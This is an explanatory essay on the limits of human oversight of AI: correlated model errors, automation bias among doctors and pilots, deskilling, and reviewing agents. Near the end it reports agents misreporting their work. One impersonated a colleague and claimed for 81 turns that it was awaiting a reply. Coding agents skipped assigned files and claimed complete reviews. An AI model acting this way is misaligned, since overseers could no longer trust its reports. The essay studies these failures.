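| Different AI models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Copies of one AI model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The human range comes from earlier research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). The AI figures come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions. Even so, at the top of the human range, a thousand people would count as little more than three independent ones.

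Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a small model bet against one another on questions with two possible answers. The market price was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether there were 5 copies or 40.

One cause is the common practice of training a model to prefer the kinds of answers that people or a scoring model rate more highly. In a larger model, this step raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75. All the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which could have exaggerated the correlation because the models learned from text containing the same misconceptions.

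### Models from different companies

An organisation might hope to avoid shared errors by buying from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same answer.

| | First set | Second set |
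|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers seem plausible to anyone. But the shared errors also affect AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

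In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with under 1% if the firms had picked applicants at random. This shows that the models agree, but not that they are wrong, because 20 perfect evaluators would all pick the same quarter and exclude the other 75%.

Combining answers from several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting improved results by less than half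 as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and again no group of models beat the best single model.

### Why better models may be more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. Ross, So and colleagues reported a similar pattern in trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar between capable models than between weaker ones. Sharing a provider made no clear difference here, although Kim and colleagues found a small effect on the multiple-choice questions.

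Strong models may share errors because they learn the same patterns from overlapping data. Another possible reason is that they get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors cluster on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Some of those questions may also have a wrong answer key, in which case two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. The trading result is based on only 21 pairs from seven models, so one unusual model could affect six of them.

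Models with more similar errors can still fail together less often. If two weak models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 15%, they fail together more often than two strong models that are each wrong on the same 5%. But the second weak model is right on half of the questions the first gets wrong, while the second strong model is right on none of them and so is no use as a check.

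Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single stock, with AI traders and random traders. When the information was sound, a higher proportion of AI traders kept the price closer to the stock's true value. Then the researchers used the same false commentary to tell every AI trader that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random trading. Only 42% of the orders from Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction, whereas every order from all three models had done so with neutral commentary.

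The experiment shows that agreement can help in ordinary conditions but become dangerous when everyone has the same bad information. It doesn't show that people would have done better, because the comparison was with random orders rather than human traders, who might also have believed the commentary. In the 2010 flash crash, both people and programs withdrew from the market.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better sign that two models are independent than which company made them. They collected ordinary writing from 38 models and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together, which reveals shared patterns in how the models construct text. They compared all 703 pairs on ten unrelated tests, adjusting for how often the other models chose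 each wrong answer.

Pairs of models with less similar patterns failed together less often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the least similar fifth. How much the models' answers differed in meaning was, by itself, almost unrelated to shared errors. The association between dissimilar patterns and fewer shared errors is modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

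### Twenty-seven programmers

Engineers were trying to make software failures independent long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more cases.

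Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers forgot one of the possible orders of three points when checking whether the points lay on a straight line. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Students from both universities made these mistakes, including the most experienced real-time programmer.

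Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had said only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. The published counts show that it could still have helped a great deal:

| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
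| Average single program | About 700 |
| Majority of three programs picked at random | About 37 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 |

Voting would therefore have removed about 95% of the failures, but the remaining rate was far higher than the theory predicted. Part of the reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which caused about half of the individual failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their faults were also correlated, and voting helped less than it had with the students. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), taking the majority of three versions cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from about 387 to 131. This is perhaps the closest available comparison between people and machines on one task, and it suggests that the students' errors were more scattered.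 But it covers only one small program, and the weak student program makes the human gain look larger.

### Whether people are independent of the machine

The students made the same mistakes even though they had no shared computer system to copy. People who read the same textbooks find the same parts of a problem hard. They may also share mistakes with an AI system, because it learned from what people wrote.

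Spiro compared the errors of three companies' models with those of forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Across five subject areas, the models' tendency to overestimate or underestimate had a correlation of 0.87 with the tendency people showed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. With only five data points, the correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, a person who reviews a model's forecast may find it convincing because they share its bias.

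The three models' errors on 568 questions were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation comes from outcomes that would surprise any forecaster. For example, two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake.

Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts had moved towards the models', but mostly because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the community moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between its earlier forecast and theirs. The plausible range ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

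This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. The later forecasts were made shortly after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, so the comparison could not measure how people use AI now.

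Even partial copying would reduce the effective number of independent reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers, like the system they review, are each wrong in 10% of cases. If each follows the system half the time and otherwise judges independently, any two follow it together in a quarter of cases. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25, and the ten count as about three independent reviewers. If each follows the system 90% of the time, they count as about 1.2, which is lower than the equivalent figure for ten copies of an AI model in the experiment by Begin and colleagues.

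### What would make a human check independent

Using a different reviewer or supplier does not guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that switching to an AI auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. A second stage helped more when its errors differed more from those of the first, but the study compared only six arrangements.

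The most dependable way to make systems err differently is to train them on separate evidence. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from chance in the training process, which retraining on the same data can reduce, from errors that come from gaps in the data. If a rare condition affects 1 patient in 10,000, a set of 10,000 random records has a 37% chance of containing no case of it. If the set contains none, every model trained on it may miss the condition, however many models there are. With 50,000 independent records, the chance of having no case would fall to under 1%.

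A doctor who reads only the model's summary of a scan has the same gap. One who examines the patient may notice what the records left out. Reviewers can also record a judgement before seeing the system's answer, which helps by avoiding the primed checks that were so common among the Australian nurses. A reviewer who forms that judgement by asking another chatbot loses much of the benefit.

Someone also has to be free to question the task itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of models, however large, judges work against a specification it did not write and can't question. If three teams had separately programmed Robodebt's income averaging, their programs would have produced the same false debts. The tribunal member who rejected those debts questioned whether an average could prove a debt at all.

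An organisation can measure independence directly by giving the system and the reviewer the same cases with known answers and counting the errors they share. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer also makes 50 errors, but 40 are on cases the system got wrong, so this reviewer can catch only 10 of the system's mistakes. Another reviewer makes 150 errors, of which 20 are on cases the system got wrong, and can catch 30. The less accurate reviewer is the better safeguard against the system's mistakes, but would also wrongly object to 130 correct decisions, while the other would wrongly object to 10.

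## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

A reviewer who could have caught the machine's mistake may still let it through if they aren't paying attention when it happens, or if they trust the machine's judgement over their own. Psychologists have studied this kind of attention since the Second World War, and many of their findings suggest that people are worst at catching the errors that happen least often.

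### Watching for something that seldom happens

The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, published the best-known experiments on the problem in 1948. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second and occasionally took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

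Rare targets are harder to find, even before attention flags. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among cluttered pictures of objects. In 2013 Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell studied the question in a breast-screening clinic. Over several months they added mammograms that showed cancer to the radiologists' normal work, and also had radiologists read the same cases in a test where half the women had cancer. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) used records from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items.

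| Task | How often a target appears | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in clutter | 50% | 7% |
| | 10% | 16% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Cancers on mammograms | 50% | 12% |
| | About 0.3% | 30% |
| Forbidden items in a game | Over 1% | About 8% |
| | Under 0.15% | About 73% |

The mammograms are the most useful comparison, because the cases were the same in both settings and the readers were professionals.

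When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. This adjustment is sensible if both errors are equally harmful, because a doubtful shape is usually harmless when targets are rare, but it is a bad one when a miss could lead to a catastrophe. Airport software plants images of weapons in luggage scans, which helps measure screeners' performance and may also reduce misses by making weapons a more common sight.

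### Why a better machine can have a worse overseer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automated plants still depend on people. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. They install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. Citing research on attention, Bainbridge doubted that even a highly motivated person could watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.

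She also argued that operators need skills from running the plant by hand to take over in an emergency, and that automation takes that practice away. The first generation of overseers can cope because they used to do the work themselves, but their successors never did. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

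Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested whether people notice when automation fails in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They gave 24 volunteers a simplified flight simulation that involved steering, managing fuel and watching engine gauges. Automation handled the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in whenever it failed to correct a fault. For some volunteers, the automation corrected either 87.5% or about 56% of faults throughout, while for others it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

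Volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. Other volunteers, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all the failures under both conditions. So people could see the failures, but constant reliability led them to focus elsewhere.

Paying less attention to a steadier system is fairly reasonable, but it can let more failures through even as the system improves. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its overseer catches 82 of those failures, so 18 get through. Engineers then halve the failures, but the improved system is so steady that the overseer catches only 33% of the remaining 50. About 34 failures now get through, nearly twice as many as before. At that lower catch rate, the engineers would have to cut the original 100 failures by nearly three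 quarters to keep the number that get through at 18.

The example's catch rates come from an experiment that varied how steady the automation was, which is only one part of reliability. In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo varied reliability itself and also found that people caught a smaller share of failures as the system improved. The harm from this is limited, because if engineers cut failures by 99%, fewer will get through unless the overseer used to catch more than 99% of them. A very reliable system with an inattentive overseer is usually safer than a bad system with an alert one, but it is a mistake to assume that the overseer will still catch the same share of failures once the reliable system is installed.

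### Missed events and bad advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two ways people rely too much on a machine. An *omission error* is failing to respond to a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is following the machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges, some with a computer aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six events, and students who had it noticed 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time.

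These students had a perfect independent source of information in front of them, as the officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command did in June 1980, but only the officers checked it. An independent source is useful only if people check it, and they have less reason to do so when the automated aid is usually right.

Airline pilots behaved much the same way in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues (1998). When a false message warned of an engine fire, the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments were normal. Many later recalled seeing another sign of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Such false memories are also a problem for investigators, because an overseer who merely followed the machine may sincerely report having checked.

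In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as students working alone to miss events the machine did not announce and to follow its bad advice. Mosier and colleagues found no advantage for crews of professional pilots either. This may be because both members of a crew receive the same recommendation from the same machine, so their errors are not independent.

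The 2000 study also tested training about automation bias, which is relevant to the European rule that overseers should be able to stay aware of that bias. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People who have learned to distrust the machine can question a recommendation, but they have nothing to question when it misses a problem and gives no alert.

### Doctors and a failing aid

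Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting steadily worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors still under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

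The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had chosen its answers so that it was right in 9 of the first 10 cases, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. In those last 10, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

A computer assigned half the participants to see the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified the sound themselves first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call requiring an answer first *cognitive forcing*, and it is a common remedy for deference. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance among lay people answering questions about nutrition.

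Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last; guessing would have given 50%. Judging first did not help. In the last block, those who judged first were right in 52% of cases and the others in 65%, although with 24 people in each group that gap could be due to chance.

In the group that judged first, people's accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not fall significantly across the blocks, even in the last one with its mismatched pictures. It fell only after they had seen the answer, so some of them must have given up correct diagnoses. They also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no worse than before. This is probably because people who keep disagreeing with a system they believe to be 96% accurate conclude that they are the ones making mistakes.

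Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had.

The results look less bleak when the participants are compared with the AI alone. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and the participants rejected more than half of its answers. But in the first block, when the AI was 90% accurate, the participants were only 81% accurate. They must have rejected between about 10% (if they corrected none of its errors) and 21% (if they corrected all of them) of its right answers.

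Schlicker and colleagues point out that their participants heard recordings without a patient, a medical history or vital signs, any of which might have exposed a wrong answer. A real system would also seldom go from good to useless within 40 cases. A slower decline could be harder to notice, but a doctor would have more time to notice it and could compare notes with colleagues.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result with fully qualified readers. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

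| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table shows how closely the ratings followed the suggestions. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not compare reading with AI to reading without it, and correct suggestions probably helped some readers reach the figures in the middle column.

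Another mammography study recorded where readers looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. They were less likely to look at the cancer and looked at it for less time. Some omission errors therefore happen because the reader never examines the evidence.

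Knowing about AI's weaknesses does little to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians its advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the physicians exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

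Bad advice from people may do as much harm as bad advice from machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made diagnoses worse under either label, even though radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. Replacing the machine with a respected colleague would not remove the tendency to defer, though the bad advice would spread less widely.

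### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's point about practice now applies to medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

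The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The same study casts doubt on some of the evidence for the AI. In the months after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI and 22.4% of those examined without it. But the rate with AI was no higher than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had it. If having the AI on some days makes doctors less careful on the others, a trial that compares examinations with and without it will overstate its value.

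The drop has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and busier doctors may find less. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

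A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate after losing it was 36.3%, no better than the original one after adjusting for differences between patients.

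Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the effect fades once doctors stop using the AI. The Polish doctors still had it on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. That explanation would fit a lapse of effort better than a loss of skill, and three months seems a short time to forget the habits of 28 years. The distinction would not help much in an emergency, because an overseer who needs a few weeks without the machine to regain their old alertness would still be unprepared when it fails.

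The risk may be different for people who learn with the machine from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that using an AI aid during training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. This retrospective study included only six doctors, so it is weak evidence against Bainbridge's prediction about the next generation. Still, an aid that points at polyps could plausibly teach people where to look.

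Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even if they seldom used those skills. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed, the last being the skill an overseer most needs.

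### When intervening does more harm than good

So far the errors have mostly been ones that people let through. But reviewers also spoil some right answers, and review raises accuracy only if they correct more than they spoil. If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, that condition is:

**e × c > (1 − e) × s**

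The condition becomes much stricter as the machine improves. The table assumes that the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors. The last column also assumes that each machine error does 100 times as much harm as a right answer the reviewer changes to a wrong one.

| Machine's error rate | Most right answers the reviewer can spoil, if errors cost the same | If the machine's errors are 100 times as costly |
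|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | No limit |
| 1% | 0.5% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% |

When a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, even a careful reviewer will probably lower average accuracy, but may still be well worth having if the rare errors are disastrous. Studies that count every error equally can still show how often people interfere.

The largest summary of studies of people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

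Who was better to begin with made a large difference. If people outperformed the AI, combining them usually gave a better result than either alone. If the AI was better, adding people usually made its results worse. Two of the experiments show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

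People who know birds can tell when an AI has probably misidentified one, but people who can barely spot a fake review can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for human oversight as AI improves, because organisations most want to automate tasks that the machine already does better than people. On those tasks, the average experiment suggests that reviewers will introduce more errors than they fix.

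Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a hard test, though, because a hospital often doesn't know whether its doctors or its software will do better on next year's patients. A combination that does slightly worse than the better of them may still do much better than the other, as it did in the last block of the heart-sound experiment.

Letting people adjust a machine's output can also make them more willing to use it without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to choose between an algorithm and an equally accurate person for help with a prediction task. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and participants were least likely to intervene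 when the recommendation was furthest from the truth. A company that offers an override to reassure its customers might therefore succeed but lose a little accuracy.

### The Allegheny call screeners

Trained staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, and Green acknowledges their case as contrary evidence. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When someone phones the county to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 a program has given the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family.

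For a time, a technical fault gave the program some wrong information, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners used the tool, since their decisions followed the scores more closely after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know the tool had a fault. The default for the highest scores was to investigate, and screeners needed a supervisor's permission to do otherwise. Some overrode mistaken scores even in those cases.

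The screeners were handling real families' cases, which makes this evidence more persuasive than another simulation. But a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the program should have displayed, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to the child's safety. The study also doesn't show what share of the dangerous errors the screeners caught. The errors were not randomly assigned, so they may have been easier to see in certain kinds of case.

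The screeners had three advantages over the heart-sound participants. They had heard the caller, who might describe a bruise or a drunken parent that no record mentioned. They could look up the family's history themselves. They had also made the same decisions without a score before 2016, so they had not learned the job from the tool.

### Knowledge, feedback and the power to refuse

Experience helped in most of the studies that measured it, though unevenly. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the healthy cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% after the AI had wrongly flagged something. Very experienced readers rated 63% of them as unremarkable both times. The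 difference is clear, but each group had only three readers. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were still wrong more often than not, and in the heart-sound study experience made no measurable difference.

Feedback lets reviewers learn when the machine fails, but most experiments leave it out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions turned out. When participants also saw the AI's explanations, the combination on average outperformed both the human and the AI alone if participants got feedback, but did worse than the better of the two if they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never learns it was wrong. These comparisons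 are between different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the difference.

However, feedback doesn't always help people notice errors. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labeled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not, but the labels were meaningless. Physicians could see which patients recovered, yet they gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" group and judged it more effective there. They did so even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on anyone.

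The doctors' choices about whom to treat may have made the evidence hard for them to see. Suppose 70% of patients recover regardless of treatment, and a doctor treats 90 of 100 "sensitive" patients. The doctor sees 63 recoveries among the treated patients and only 7 among the other 10. The recovery rate is 70% in both groups, but it is easy to mistake the 63 recoveries for proof that the treatment works. To learn that the machine is wrong, a reviewer sometimes has to go against its advice in enough cases to compare the results.

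A reviewer who reaches the right answer may still act on the machine's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with misleading estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. They made the opposite mistake, a wrong classification with the right plan, in only 4.3%. The trainees had formal authority to overrule the machine, but they may have thought a mistake would be easier to defend if the machine had made it too.

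Making people accountable for their decisions can change this, depending on what they have to justify. In another experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, students who were told they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who had to justify how fast they responded did not improve. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how many cases they clear should therefore expect no improvement.

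### From ordinary errors to rare disasters

Almost every experiment described here used frequent errors, because researchers can't keep participants for a year waiting for one. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of about 100 events, and the radiologists' aid failed in 12 of 40. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, likewise used as many women with cancer as without, though a normal screening clinic might see a few cancers in 1,000 women. People miss more targets as targets become rarer, so these experiments probably overstate how often people would catch the errors of a system that fails once in 10,000 cases.

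Real stakes could make people more careful than they are in experiments, where participants know that nobody will die if they misjudge a recorded heartbeat. The students who had to justify their accuracy did try harder. But the radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers thought they were reading ordinary patients' scans, so professional responsibility did not make up for how rarely cancers appeared. Real overseers also get tired and have other duties, and they may have watched the same system work properly for years.

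How well the experiments predict behaviour in a disaster depends on whether the machine fails silently or with an alarm. When a warning system misses a real attack, its operators see an ordinary quiet screen. The studies of attention, rarity and automation all suggest that people would miss this kind of omission error unless another source alerted them, so their catch rate could be close to zero.

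A false alarm draws the officer's attention, so the lapses in vigilance that Mackworth studied hardly arise. Petrov and the Americans in 1980 also had good reason to think that an alarm was usually wrong, whereas the radiologists had good reason to think their machine was usually right. This may be why the officers doubted their machines much more readily than the doctors did. Because of this difference, the medical results should not be used to estimate how often an officer would believe a false warning in peacetime.

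The doctors are a closer match for an officer in a severe crisis, when an attack seems plausible and the system has an excellent record. Such an officer might also resemble the participants who began to doubt their own hearing because the machine kept disagreeing with them. Nobody can realistically recreate such a crisis in an experiment. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they wanted before answering, but an officer would have only a few minutes to decide.

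## Whether people can keep up with AI agents

The doctors in the heart-sound study judged one answer at a time. An *AI agent* is software that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, to reach a goal. It may take hundreds of actions before a person looks at the result, and the error an overseer needs to find could be anywhere among them.

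### Errors in a long series

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the task fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing N of them without an error is 0.99^N, which falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this figure only as a baseline, because agents can correct errors and because one error can make the next more likely.

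They also give a simple model that includes correction. At each step, an error has a 3% chance of appearing, and an existing error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. Without correction, a 100-step run has about a 10% chance of avoiding such a failure. If each step also brings a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, that figure rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much an overseer could help by finding errors while they can still be corrected.

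Wang and colleagues then studied records of 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The original fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. By the study's assessment, human review could have reached the fault in 33% of the runs, and an independent automated judge in 74%. A language model made these assessments from old records, and nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer in place.

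An overseer who doesn't have time to read the record may rely on the agent's reports about its work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who read only those reports would have had no reason to intervene.

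They also cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent's report claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. So more than half of all runs ended with a misleading report.

### How long review takes

A short formula gives the number of people needed to check every action:

**reviewers = agents × actions per hour × minutes per review / 60**

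Take ten agents that each perform 30 actions an hour, and a review that takes two minutes.

| Share of actions reviewed | Reviews an hour | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 10 |
| One in ten | 30 | 1 |
| One in a hundred | 3 | 0.1 |

Reviewing every action takes one person per agent, which removes much of the reason for using agents. A single person who tried to approve 300 actions in an hour would have 12 seconds for each.

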